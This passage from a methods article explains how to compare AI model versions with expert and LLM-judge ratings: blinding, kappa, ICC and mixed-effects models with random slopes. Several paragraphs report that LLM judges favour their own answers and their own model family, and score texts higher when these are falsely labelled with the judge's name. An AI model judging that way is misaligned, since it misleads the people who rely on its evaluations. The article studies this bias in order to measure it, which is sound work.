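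Researchers can check blinding by asking raters afterwards to guess which text came from the newer version. If 14 raters were only guessing, 11 or more would be right about 3% of the time (own calculation). But a high success rate doesn't prove that blinding failed, because raters may simply assume that the better text is the newer one. Researchers can therefore also ask raters for their reasons. "GPT-5 always writes like that" is more worrying than "it was more thorough", because it suggests that the rater recognised the model.

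A stronger test changes the labels. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared judgements of literary style when readers saw true labels, no labels, or labels that presented AI writing as human and human writing as AI. The same design would work for versions. Let V be the real version effect and L the extra lead that the newer version gets from its name. If the label simply adds to the score, then

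gap with true labels = V + L

gap with swapped labels = V − L

If GPT-5's lead is 0.9 points with true labels and 0.3 with swapped ones, V is 0.6 and L is 0.3. (These scores are invented.)

### Two studies without full blinding

*An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs* (Vu-Han, Regényi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions' answers to ten common questions about curvature of the spine. Six spine surgeons rated each answer from 1 (excellent) to 4 (unsatisfactory). They knew which version had written each answer and had no calibration session. The ratings did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.59), and a mixed-effects model estimated the difference at 0.13 points, with an uncertainty of 0.11.

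If that 0.11 is a standard error, the data are hard to reconcile with an average gap of more than about 0.35 points in these surgeons' ratings (own calculation). But the surgeons' expectations may also have affected their ratings. Those who expected the paid version to be better may have scored it generously, hiding a real weakness, or held it to a higher standard, hiding a real advantage. Nobody can work out the size or direction of this bias from the scores. Vu-Han and colleagues rightly say that their result doesn't show that the versions are equivalent or that either one is superior.

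The surgeons in the thyroid study scored ChatGPT 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro blind. ChatGPT 5 came out later, and the surgeons knew when they were scoring it. As planned, Yasser and colleagues repeated the analysis without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro still came first and ChatGPT 4.1 last, and the differences remained significant on all four criteria. The unblinded scores therefore did not create the differences among the other four models.

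An analysis that leaves out ChatGPT 5 doesn't help with the version comparison, because it has no newer ChatGPT to compare with ChatGPT 4.1. ChatGPT 5 scored higher than ChatGPT 4.1 on median accuracy (4.2 vs. 4.0) and median relevance (4.6 vs. 4.1). The differences could reflect better answers, the surgeons' expectations or a change in their standards between the two rounds. The team could have separated these explanations by mixing ChatGPT 4.1's old answers with ChatGPT 5's, removing the names and having the surgeons score both sets together.

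### Percent agreement and kappa

*Percent agreement* is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same judgement. It can look high even if the raters aren't looking at the same things. Suppose two lawyers each approve 70 of 100 answers:

| | Lawyer B approves | Lawyer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A approves | 57 | 13 |
| Lawyer A rejects | 13 | 17 |

They agree on 57 + 17 = 74 answers. If each had approved 70% of them at random, they would both have approved 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both rejected 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, which makes 58% agreement by chance. Cohen's *kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

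κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.38

(The counts are invented.) A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The same 74% agreement can produce different values of kappa, depending on how often each rater approves answers. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), two clinicians agreed on 74% of 50 answers. One approved 52% of the answers and the other 70%, so the agreement expected by chance was about 51% and kappa was 0.47. The clinicians in OpenAI's comparison of sensitive conversations agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but readers can't tell how far that is above chance without their approval rates.

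When nearly all the outputs are bad, raters will agree on most of them by chance, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Philipp's physicians agreed on 89% of the answers from a small model that was usually wrong and on 83% of those from a larger model with a more even record, but kappa was lower for the small model, at 0.62 compared with 0.66. A study should report both percent agreement and kappa, along with how often each rater approved the outputs.

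### The intraclass correlation

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs. With a single rater per output it is

ICC = outputs / (outputs + raters + error)

where each word stands for a variance. "Raters" covers differences in harshness, and "error" covers everything else, such as a rater who dislikes one particular answer. An ICC of 0.04, the figure for the six scoliosis surgeons, means that almost none of the variation reflected which answer they were reading. Part of the reason may be that the answers were similar. Their median ratings mostly ranged from 2 to 3, and even careful raters can't separate texts of equal quality.

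Averaging several raters reduces the last two terms, so the ICC of an average is higher. If R₁ is the ICC of one rater and R_k that of the average of k raters, then

R_k = k R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) R₁)

R₁ = R_k / (k − (k − 1) R_k)

If the average of two raters' scores has an ICC of 0.66, the ICC for a single rater is therefore 0.66 / (2 − 0.66), or about 0.49. Papers usually label the single-rater ICC as ICC(2,1) and the average-score ICC as ICC(2,k). Georgiou reports ICCs of 0.86 to 0.96 and calls them excellent, but doesn't say which kind they are.

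| Study | One rater | Average of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Vu-Han and colleagues, 6 surgeons | 0.04 | 0.20* |
| Yasser and colleagues, accuracy, 3 surgeons | 0.21* | 0.44 |
| Jafari and colleagues, all criteria, 3 psychiatrists | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Kiuchi and colleagues, four of five criteria, about 9 experts per session | 0.20–0.26 | 0.69–0.76* |
| Georgiou, 6 or 14 raters, if the reported figures are averages | 0.30–0.80* | 0.86–0.96 |

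(Asterisks mark own calculations.)

If Georgiou's figures are averages, the reliability of a single rater may have been much lower. The average is the right figure for judging the panel's mean score, but the single-rater figure matters to someone planning a study with fewer raters.

Yasser and colleagues also calculated Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when most scores fall in a narrow range. AC2 was 0.61 to 0.73, while the average-score ICCs were 0.34 to 0.44. The researchers consider AC2 more accurate, and it does show that the surgeons' scores were usually close together. But raters who give every answer a 4 also have close scores, and they can't tell an old version from a new one. The ICC is more relevant for comparing versions because it reflects whether the raters could distinguish between the answers.

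### Agreement without accuracy, and disagreement without error

Raters can agree because they share a mistake. If none of Georgiou's 14 linguists looked up a reference, they could all give a text with an invented citation a 5 and agree perfectly. Shared expectations can also raise agreement. On three of the four criteria, the thyroid surgeons' ICC was highest for ChatGPT 5, the only model whose name they knew. Its answers may have been easier to judge, or the surgeons may have had similar expectations of a new ChatGPT.

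Raters can also disagree for good reasons. Jafari's psychiatrists differed most on whether an answer stated the AI's limits. One of them gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the other gave a 4, so averaging their scores would give those 163 answers a 3, which reflects neither opinion.

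If a new version added the reminder to every answer, the strict psychiatrist's scores would jump while the other's would barely change. An average gain of about 1 point would not show the reason, so researchers can report the version effect for each rater and ask raters why they differ.

Jafari and colleagues argue that such disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies and that better measurement can't resolve it. That seems only partly right. Both psychiatrists would give almost the same response if they were asked whether the answer includes a statement that it comes from an AI. They would still disagree about how much that reminder matters, but a hospital can decide for itself how much weight to give it.

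Poorly specified tasks also cause disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, mostly where the answer was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Adding the patient's age or current medicines to a prompt may therefore improve agreement more than replacing a rater.

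Differences in harshness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in these yes-or-no judgements, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual ones barely changed the rate of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute another 81.8% to the individual case and interpret this share as noise in the physicians' judgements. But their model has no separate term for the answer, so this figure also includes real differences between answers that met a criterion and those that didn't.

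### When a language model does the rating

A model can rate thousands of outputs at little cost, and it doesn't have to score like an expert to measure a version effect. If it gives both versions 1.5 points too many, the error disappears when researchers subtract one average from the other. In symbols,

model's gap = experts' gap + (b_new − b_old)

where b is how far the model's scores exceed the experts' for each version. Only the difference between the two biases matters.

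The counselling study shows how large that difference can be. Kiuchi and colleagues used 18 Japanese sessions in which one AI played a counsellor and another a client. The six clients each met three AI counsellors, and two of these were GPT-4-turbo, once with minimal instructions and once with a structured procedure. In the terms used here, those are two versions. The 15 experts gave each session 8 to 10 ratings per criterion, and four newer models scored every session three times. The table shows how much higher the structured version scored, on a scale from 1 to 5 (own calculations from the reported averages):

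| Rater | Partnership with the client | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | +1.11 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.39 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +2.92 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.19 | −0.06 |
| Fable 5 | +1.89 | −0.47 |

Every model's ratings favored the same version as the experts' on partnership, although Gemini's greatly exaggerated the gap. But GPT-5.5's and Fable 5's ratings of overall quality favored the version the experts rated lower, so a researcher who had tested these judges only on partnership would have trusted them too much. The models' explanations often listed a respectful tone, clear structure and quick planning as strengths where the experts saw shallow responses to emotion.

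Consistent scores from a model judge don't show that it agrees with experts. The ICC between a model's own repeated scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, and models with high values didn't always score close to the experts. Hamna and colleagues likewise found that model judges gave very stable scores, but in a narrower range than people did. A narrow range can make a real difference between versions look small.

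Models do better as judges when the question has a short, definite answer. Philipp and colleagues had five models answer 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards, then asked physicians and nine model judges, all of whom could see the reference answer, whether each answer was correct. To compare the two groups fairly, they held out one physician at a time and measured that physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine physicians. The average kappa was 0.709. The best model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the full panel, so it agreed with the physicians about as well as a typical physician did. But it never abstained, even on the hardest questions.

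Judging whether "beta blocker" matches a reference answer is much easier than judging a lesson plan. A model used as a rater may reasonably replace most expert ratings if it has agreed with experts on the same criterion and similar texts, and if its errors are about equally large for both versions being compared. Checking the second condition requires expert ratings of the new version's outputs, so validating the rater before that version's release isn't enough.

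### Judges from the same model line

In the German study, five models judged their own answers. Four approved them more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points, and the fifth approved its own less often. In five of six comparisons, judges also favoured answers by another model from their own family, by 4 to 12 points. General leniency could explain some of this, because a judge that approves nearly everything will also approve its own answers.

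Afrasyab's study separates a judge's general leniency from its bias towards its own answers. It removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations and tested whether models would notice that information was missing. Four models answered, and the same four models scored all 200 answers. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own answers overconfident, the second-best result. According to the other three judges, the figure was 30%, which put GPT-5.5 third, close to last place. GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall, but after a correction for this, judging itself still improved its result by about 11 percentage points.

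With only 50 conversations, that figure for GPT-5.5, taken alone, could be due to chance. Across all four models, the test of whether judges favored their own provider gave p = 0.04. Afrasyab compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings, so the lowest p-value the test could produce was 1/24, or about 0.04.

Using judges from several companies doesn't remove the errors they share. Two independent clinicians, who didn't know which model had written each answer, approved 52% and 70% of a sample of 50. The judges approved 66% to 84%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 answers that all four judges approved.

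These biases are a particular problem when the judge comes from the model line under test. If GPT-5 judges GPT-4 against GPT-5, any preference for its own writing helps only the newer version. A third model from the same line may favour both, but probably not equally. As a hypothetical example, suppose experts would approve 70% of the answers from each version. If the judge adds 11 points to the newer version, whose style is closer to its own, and 4 points to the older one, the results will be 81% and 74%, a 7-point improvement that doesn't exist. The judge may also have learned the same false facts as the version it is judging, in which case it will miss those errors.

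Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing judge models from other companies that are unrelated to either version. They should also hide the version names from these judges. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that scores for informativeness rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when a text was falsely labeled with the judge's own name.

### How many expert reviews are still needed

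*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes using an LLM judge to supplement experts instead of replacing them. The judge rates all N outputs, and experts rate a random sample of n. In the simplest case, the estimate is the judge's average over all N outputs plus a correction, which is the experts' average minus the judge's average on the sample. For example, if the judge's average were 4.2 and experts rated the sampled outputs 0.5 points lower on average than the judge did, the estimate would be 3.7. The random sample keeps the estimate valid even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge saves less expert work.

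The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in expert ratings that the model's ratings predict. Let n* be the number of expert ratings the study would need without a model. Rearranging Kim's formula gives

n = N (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

For n* = 200, R² = 0.70 and N = 2,000, this is 600/9.3, or 65 expert ratings. However many outputs the model rates, n can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. Experts should also review more of the outputs for which the model predicts their ratings poorly. In one of Kim's examples, the model rates 500 outputs of a kind for which it predicts expert ratings well (R² = 0.8) and 500 of a kind for which it predicts them poorly (R² = 0.3). The cheapest design then needs 33 expert reviews of the first kind and 61 of the second.

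An R² of 0.70 may be optimistic for open-ended writing. If each answer went to one randomly chosen psychiatrist from a panel like Jafari's, differences between the answers would explain only about 27% of the variation in scores. A model based only on the answers couldn't explain more than that, so n would be about 150 instead of 65 (own calculation).

In a version comparison, the judge needs to predict the difference in expert scores between two outputs for the same task. A judge can predict which tasks produce good answers but fail to predict which version's answer experts will prefer. Its R² might be 0.70 for scores but zero for differences, and the researchers would then need all 200 expert comparisons. In a pilot study, researchers should therefore have experts score both versions' outputs on the same tasks, then calculate R² from the differences.

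## Estimating the version effect with a mixed-effects model

Georgiou's 14 linguists each rated two lesson plans on six criteria, which makes 12 ratings per linguist and 168 in total (own calculation). One harsh linguist therefore lowered 12 scores, and one who disliked GPT-4's plan may have marked it down on all six criteria. An ordinary regression would ignore this and compare the versions as if 168 different people had each supplied one rating.

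Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, use an imaginary cat-food company to explain the problem. The company tests two recipes on seven cats, one for each day of the week. Every day for 28 days, it feeds that day's cat one recipe in the morning and the other in the evening, in varying order. The cats eat an average of 92.9 grams of the first recipe and 107.2 grams of the second. A test gives p = 0.09 if it treats the 56 meals as independent, but they aren't independent, because each cat ate eight of them.

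Raters differ in harshness and in which version they prefer, much as cats differ in appetite and in which recipe they prefer. Ignoring these two differences causes opposite errors. A cat with a big appetite eats more of both recipes, so its appetite cancels out when we compare the recipes within each cat. An analysis that ignores appetite treats it as noise and may miss a real difference between the recipes. A cat's preference for one recipe doesn't cancel out. If most of the seven cats happen to prefer the second recipe, another month of meals will show the same result, even though other cats might have no preference. An analysis that ignores these preferences will too often find differences that don't exist.

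### Building the regression

A mixed-effects model can allow for both. The basic form adds up seven terms:

score = intercept + version + criterion + version × criterion + rater + task + error

- The *intercept* is the older version's expected score on one criterion, the reference criterion, from a typical rater on a typical task.
- *Version* is what the newer version gains or loses on that criterion.
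- *Criterion* is how much higher or lower the older version scores on each of the other criteria.
- *Version × criterion* is the interaction, the amount by which the version effect on another criterion differs from the effect on the reference criterion.
- *Rater* and *task* are random intercepts, which allow for harsh raters and for tasks that get low scores from everyone.
- *Error* is whatever remains.

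Suppose accuracy is the reference criterion, the intercept is 3.2 and the version term is 0.6. The older version scores 0.5 higher on clarity than on accuracy, and the interaction for clarity is −0.4. A rater who scores 0.3 below average now judges the newer version's clarity on a task that scores 0.2 above average. The expected score is

3.2 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 3.8

If the rater gives a 4, the error is 0.2. (The numbers are invented.)

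The first four terms are fixed effects, and the regression estimates a separate number for each version and criterion. For raters and tasks, it estimates how widely they vary, usually assuming that their departures from the average follow a normal distribution. Researchers could instead estimate a fixed effect for each rater, but *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* points out that only random effects support predictions about groups outside the data. A researcher who wants to know what other linguists would think therefore needs random effects for raters.

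### Letting the version effect vary

The basic form allows for harshness but not for taste, because it gives every rater the same version effect. Random slopes remove that restriction. In R, a free programming language for statistics, the formula with slopes for raters and tasks is

```
score ~ version * criterion + (1 + version | rater) + (1 + version | task)
```

The star stands for version, criterion and their interaction. Inside the brackets, 1 is the random intercept, "version" is the random slope and the vertical bar means "for each". R also estimates the correlation between intercepts and slopes. They are often correlated, because a lenient rater who gave the older version the top score of 5 can't score the newer one higher.

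| Part of the formula | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Version, criterion and their interaction | The average version effect can differ between criteria |
| Intercept for each rater | Some raters are harsher, by the same amount on every text and criterion |
| Slope for each rater | Some raters prefer the newer version more than others do |
| Intercept for each task | Some tasks get higher scores with both versions |
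| Slope for each task | The newer version gains more on some tasks than on others |
| Error (R adds it automatically) | The remaining differences are unrelated to each other and equally large throughout |

When each version writes one output per task, the task slope also includes chance variation in the quality of those outputs. When each version writes several outputs per task, researchers can add `(1 | output)` to model that variation separately. Each output comes from only one version, so it can have an intercept but no version slope. Kiuchi and colleagues included such an intercept for each of their 18 counselling sessions and one for each expert. They didn't include slopes for the experts, so their analysis assumes that every expert has the same preference between the AI counsellors.

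We can calculate what leaving out the slopes costs. Suppose n_R raters score both versions' outputs on n_T tasks, with one output per version and a single criterion. The standard error (SE) of the version effect is then given by

SE² = s_R²/n_R + s_T²/n_T + 2s²/(n_R n_T)

where s_R and s_T are the standard deviations of the version effect between raters and between tasks, and s is that of the error. A regression with only random intercepts reports little more than the last term.

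Take ten raters, 20 tasks, s_R = 0.4, s_T = 0.6 and s = 0.8. The true standard error is 0.20, but the regression without slopes reports about 0.09. If the two versions were equally good on average, about 39% of such studies would still find a "significant" difference, instead of the intended 5%. (The inputs are invented and the results are own calculations.)

An early study with both kinds of slope came from the AI company DeepMind. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups of people in the UK for their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Four configurations of DeepMind's Chinchilla model then wrote statements that the whole group might accept, and the participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The regression formula was

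```
Likert_rating ~ model_variant + (1 + model_variant | participant) + (1 + model_variant | question)
```

Bakker and colleagues included the slopes because a configuration might do better on some questions than on others, and participants might prefer different configurations. The best configuration wrote 16 drafts and chose the one with the highest predicted approval. It beat an otherwise identical configuration that wrote only one draft, with a coefficient of 0.12 (standard error 0.047, p = 0.011). The single-draft configuration beat one that had three examples in its prompt but no extra training, with a coefficient of 0.40 (standard error 0.055). Because the regression treated the ratings as ordered categories, these coefficients aren't points on the rating scale. Both standard errors allow for differences between participants and between questions, so the results are reasonable evidence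 about people and questions outside the study.

Many later studies use only intercepts. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalising language models, each participant rated four models from 0 to 100 in four domains. Four ratings per model would have been enough to include a slope for each participant, but the regression has only an intercept. It therefore assumes that the gap between any two models is the same for everyone, which is doubtful in a study of personalisation.

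### What the "version" coefficient measures

By default, R uses *treatment coding*, which represents categories with 0s and 1s. The older version gets a 0 and the newer one a 1, and the reference criterion gets a 0 in all the columns for the other criteria. This makes the interaction terms zero for the reference criterion, so the "version" coefficient is the version effect on that criterion alone. In the invented example above, it is 0.6, the gain on accuracy. The gain on clarity is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the average gain over the two criteria is 0.4.

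The version coefficient applies to every criterion in a regression without interactions, so it is easy to mistake it for the average effect when the model includes an interaction. For this reason, the psychology paper *Successful Prediction Is Associated With Enhanced Encoding* ran its regressions both with and without the interaction.

Georgiou's paper seems to make this mistake. It gives one coefficient for each domain, describes it as the difference between GPT-5 and "the intercept term", and uses it to decide whether GPT-5 did better in the domain overall. Apart from rounding, all five coefficients match the results for the first criterion in their domain. The criteria are labelled with letters, and R uses the alphabetically first label as the reference unless the researcher chooses another. The table gives GPT-5's score minus GPT-4's. The averages are my own calculations.

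| Domain | First criterion | Reported coefficient | Average over all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson plan | Alignment with learning objectives | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Assessment | Validity | −0.22 | 0.17 |
| Clinical diagnosis | Accuracy | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| Research | Relevance | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Ethics | Bias avoidance | 0.93 | 0.67 |

In the assessment domain, GPT-4 scored about 0.2 points higher than GPT-5 on validity, but GPT-5 scored 0.17 points higher on average. Georgiou concludes from the version coefficient's p-value of 0.26 that the versions performed equally well in this domain, but that p-value applies only to validity.

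In the other domains the coefficient and the average both favour GPT-5, but this agreement depended on which criterion came first. If clarity and practicality had come first for lesson plans, the same regression on the same ratings would have given a coefficient of −0.86 with a t-value of −4.38, and a reader could have concluded that GPT-4 was significantly better at planning lessons.

Researchers can avoid this by coding the versions as −0.5 and +0.5 and using *effect coding* for the criteria. As *A novel method for modelling interaction between categorical variables* explains, the main effect is then an unweighted average, and the interactions are deviations from it. Researchers can also keep R's default coding and estimate the average as a separate comparison. The tutorial *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018) recommends choosing such comparisons before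 seeing the averages, because they test a specific hypothesis, unlike a general test for any difference between conditions.

The confusion is common in psycholinguistics, where many researchers learned these methods. Brehm and Alday's *Contrast coding choices in a decade of mixed models* reports that two papers that introduced mixed-effects models to the field in 2008 both used R's default coding. It checked 3,384 papers for a clear description of the coding, and argues that opaque descriptions have harmed the field. One sentence in a methods section would be enough, such as "The version coefficient is the average difference over all six criteria."

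### The missing rater slope in Georgiou's study

Georgiou's regression apparently lacks a version slope for each rater, which is needed to judge whether GPT-5's average lead of 0.17 in assessment could be due to chance. The paper says only that rater was a random factor, which suggests that each rater had only an intercept.

The standard error of a single criterion's difference in this domain is 0.19. For an average over k criteria, it is

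SE of the average = SE of one criterion × √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

where r is the correlation between a rater's version differences on different criteria. Without a rater slope, the regression assumes that r is zero. A linguist who preferred GPT-5's assessment on validity would then be no more likely than anyone else to prefer it on feedback. With five criteria, the standard error of the average is 0.08 and the t-value is about 2.0, close to the usual threshold for significance.

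If r is 1, each linguist's preference is equally strong on every criterion, and five criteria give no more information than one. The standard error stays at 0.19 and the t-value is about 0.9. The true r is probably somewhere in between, because a rater's overall impression usually affects several criteria. If the linguists' version effects varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, for instance, the t-value would be about 1.1. (These are all our own calculations.) The data therefore show neither that GPT-5 was better at assessment nor that the two versions were equal.

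Leaving out the slope also makes the 0.19 too small, by a factor of up to about 1.35. Even with the largest correction and r at 1, GPT-5's average lead in each of the other four domains is at least 2.6 times its standard error (own calculations). The missing slope therefore barely affects the conclusion that the raters preferred GPT-5's texts in those domains.

### A radiology study with three versions

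*Evaluating the role of large language models in supporting patient education* (Einspänner, Schwab and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o on questions that patients ask before a scan. Two radiologists wrote the questions and a third removed duplicates, which left 29 about CT scans, 30 about MRI and 31 about digital subtraction angiography (DSA), a way of imaging blood vessels with X-rays. The questions were in German and English, and included whether a patient with a pacemaker can have an MRI scan.

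Each version answered each question five times through the API, with the default settings and a prompt to act as a radiologist and give understandable, empathetic answers. Two radiologists rated the medical accuracy and clarity of the answers on a five-point scale, and two medical physicists assessed technical and radiation-protection issues. The intraclass correlation of the average score was 0.66 for the radiologists and 0.83 for the physicists.

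The share of questions whose five answers had a median score of 4 or more rose with each version:

| Type of question | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 35.8% | 63.9% | 77.8% |
| Medical | 17.0% | 39.9% | 53.4% |
| Physics | 22.7% | 48.7% | 65.7% |

Einspänner and colleagues then fitted a separate mixed-effects model for each profession, with version, type of scan and their interaction as fixed effects. For the physicians, the coefficient was 1.225 for GPT-4-turbo and 1.275 for GPT-4o (95% confidence interval 1.014 to 1.535). The reference categories are apparently GPT-3.5-turbo and CT, so these coefficients measure gains over GPT-3.5-turbo on CT questions only. The interaction coefficient for GPT-4o and DSA was −0.486 (−0.793 to −0.179).

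The paper describes this interaction as a "significant performance decrease" and concludes that the newer versions struggle with specialised clinical questions. But the interaction is the difference between two gains. GPT-4o's gain on DSA questions was

1.275 − 0.486 = 0.789 points

with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.95 (own calculation from the reported intervals). The physicians therefore gave GPT-4o clearly higher scores than GPT-3.5-turbo for DSA too, though the improvement was smaller than for CT.

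The interaction alone doesn't show that GPT-4o's DSA answers were worse than its CT answers, because that also depends on how GPT-3.5-turbo scored on the two kinds of scan, which the text of the paper doesn't report. If GPT-3.5-turbo scored the same on both, GPT-4o would be about 0.5 points lower on DSA than on CT. If GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.6 points higher on DSA, GPT-4o would still be about 0.1 points higher on DSA.

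In the physicists' ratings, GPT-4-turbo gained 0.548 points on CT questions. Its interaction with MRI was +0.505, so the gain on MRI questions was 1.053 points (own calculation). Einspänner and colleagues take the different patterns as a sign that clinical and technical experts judge the versions differently. The two regressions don't test that, because each covers only one profession. The two groups also judged different qualities, so a difference between the professions could be due to the criteria.

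A joint regression would need an interaction between profession and version, and a version slope for each rater. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated this kind of design with 24 participants. Without a slope for each participant, the test falsely detected an interaction in 17% of simulated studies with four ratings per participant in each condition, and in 40% of those with 16. With the slope, the rate was about 6%. With only two raters per profession, though, no regression could provide much evidence about how physicians and physicists differ in general.

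The only random effect in the radiology regressions was an intercept for each question, with no intercept or slope for raters, no version slope for questions and no term for outputs. The reported intervals are therefore probably too narrow. The interval for GPT-4o's 1.275-point gain would include zero only if its standard error were almost five times as large, but for the DSA interaction 1.6 times would be enough (own calculations). We can be confident that these physicians found GPT-4o better than GPT-3.5-turbo, but a better analysis might not show that the gain was smaller on DSA.

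*CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) describes a free program that makes the same simplification easy to repeat. It runs every combination of an AI system's components, collects ratings and fits a mixed-effects model with an intercept for each question but no slopes. One test showed an interaction much like the radiology one. Without documents to consult, the largest of three language models scored 1.13 out of 2 and the smallest 0.36, but the gap narrowed when the system could look up relevant text.

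Lukassen and colleagues also included a component that returned every answer unchanged, and the program correctly found no significant effect. This check is useful, but it can't reveal the false positives caused by missing slopes, because those come from changes that help on some questions, hurt on others and average out to zero. The unchanged answers had no effect on any question.

### How many random slopes to include

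Barr and colleagues recommend the "maximal" model, which includes every random slope the design allows. They simulated experiments with 24 participants and 12 or 24 items, such as words, in which each participant saw each item once and the true effect was zero. Models with only random intercepts found a significant effect in 44% of the experiments with 12 items and 50% of those with 24. Maximal models did so in about 6%. The intercept-only models had more false positives with 24 items because their reported standard error shrank, while the uncertainty from having only 24 participants did not.

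Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) reply in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that unnecessary random slopes make real effects harder to detect. They simulated 50 participants responding to 20 items, with a true difference of 25 milliseconds in response time. When the effect was the same for every participant and item, the maximal model detected it 36% of the time and the intercept-only model 46%. They suggest starting with the maximal model and removing terms until the fit gets significantly worse, using a threshold of p = 0.2 so that doubtful terms tend to stay.

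The two sides disagree partly because they simulated different data. In Barr and colleagues' experiments, the slope variance had the same range as the error variance. Matuschek and colleagues used slopes whose standard deviation was never more than 40% of the error's (own calculation), but even then their procedure nearly always kept the slopes when these were large. The best choice therefore depends on how much version effects vary.

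In Georgiou's study, the standard deviation of the version effect between the five tasks is about 0.4 points after subtracting the variation that raters alone would cause, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.6 (own calculations). These estimates are too rough to settle the matter, because the five tasks come from different domains and the 0.4 includes chance differences between single outputs. But the ratio of the two standard deviations is closer to that in Barr and colleagues' simulations, so version comparisons should normally include a slope for tasks. The case for a rater slope is similar, because raters can disagree about what a criterion requires, as the psychiatrists in the previous section did.

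With all these terms, the software sometimes fails to find a solution or reports a *singular fit*, which usually means it has estimated a variance as zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1. According to *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (Bates, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015), a failure to find a solution typically means the model is too complex for the data, and changing the estimation method won't help. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), which compares how people and language models judge "if" sentences, had singular fits with full random slopes and kept only random intercepts for its language models.

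The correlations between intercepts and slopes are usually the best terms to remove first. In Barr and colleagues' simulations, models without these correlations had almost the same false-positive rate as maximal models. The version slopes should go last. With only a few raters, a non-significant test for a slope is weak evidence that the slope is absent. Matuschek and colleagues note that in a balanced design, the choice of random effects changes only the standard error, not the estimated effect. Researchers can therefore report the standard error with and without the version slopes to show how much the choice matters.

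The dispute over random slopes is still open. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how listeners adapt to unfamiliar accents, describes them as a major area of uncertainty, although random intercepts are not controversial.

### Few raters, or only one task

Many version comparisons have five raters or fewer. The simulation study *Fixed or random?* found that estimates of how much groups (here, raters) vary become reasonably stable with about five groups and tend towards zero with fewer. Having few groups did not, on average, worsen the false-positive rate for the main effect. Switching to a fixed effect for each group after a singular fit made the test more conservative. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* (Gomes, 2022) also found, in simple simulated cases, that having few groups hardly affected the estimate of the main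 effect or its uncertainty.

With five raters, a simple check is to calculate each rater's average difference between the versions, then a 95% confidence interval for the mean of those five numbers, as in the first section's example with six clinicians. This accounts for differences in how harshly raters score and in how much they prefer one version. If every rater scored everything, the check gives essentially the same answer about raters as a regression with rater slopes. The interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the estimate with five raters, 4.30 with three and 12.7 with two.

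Guo and colleagues estimated their AI system's lead at 0.78 points (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87), using a regression with random intercepts but no random slopes for the three clinicians who rated the answers. Suppose the system's average leads in the three clinicians' ratings were 0.60, 0.80 and 0.94 points (invented figures). The mean would still be 0.78, but the 95% interval for clinicians in general, calculated here from those three leads, would run from 0.36 to 1.20. The system would still be ahead, but the size of its lead would be much less certain.

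Researchers with two or three raters can also treat them as fixed effects and limit their claim to those raters' judgement. A hospital might accept that limit if the same two consultants will approve every answer before patients see it.

If every rating in a study concerns the same task, the regression can't separate the task's intercept from the overall intercept, or the task's slope from the version effect. Georgiou's separate regressions for the five domains therefore contain no task term, and their standard errors cover only the uncertainty from raters.

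That omission affects the lesson-plan result far more than the missing rater slope does. GPT-5 leads by an average of 0.71 points, with a standard error of 0.08 if the criteria vary independently and 0.20 if they vary together. If the version effect varied as much between lesson topics as it did between Georgiou's five tasks, the standard error for lesson planning in general would be about 0.44, and the t-value would fall from at least 3.6 to about 1.6 (own calculations). The variation between lesson topics may well be smaller, but nobody can estimate it from one plan per version.

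## Treating ratings as ordered categories

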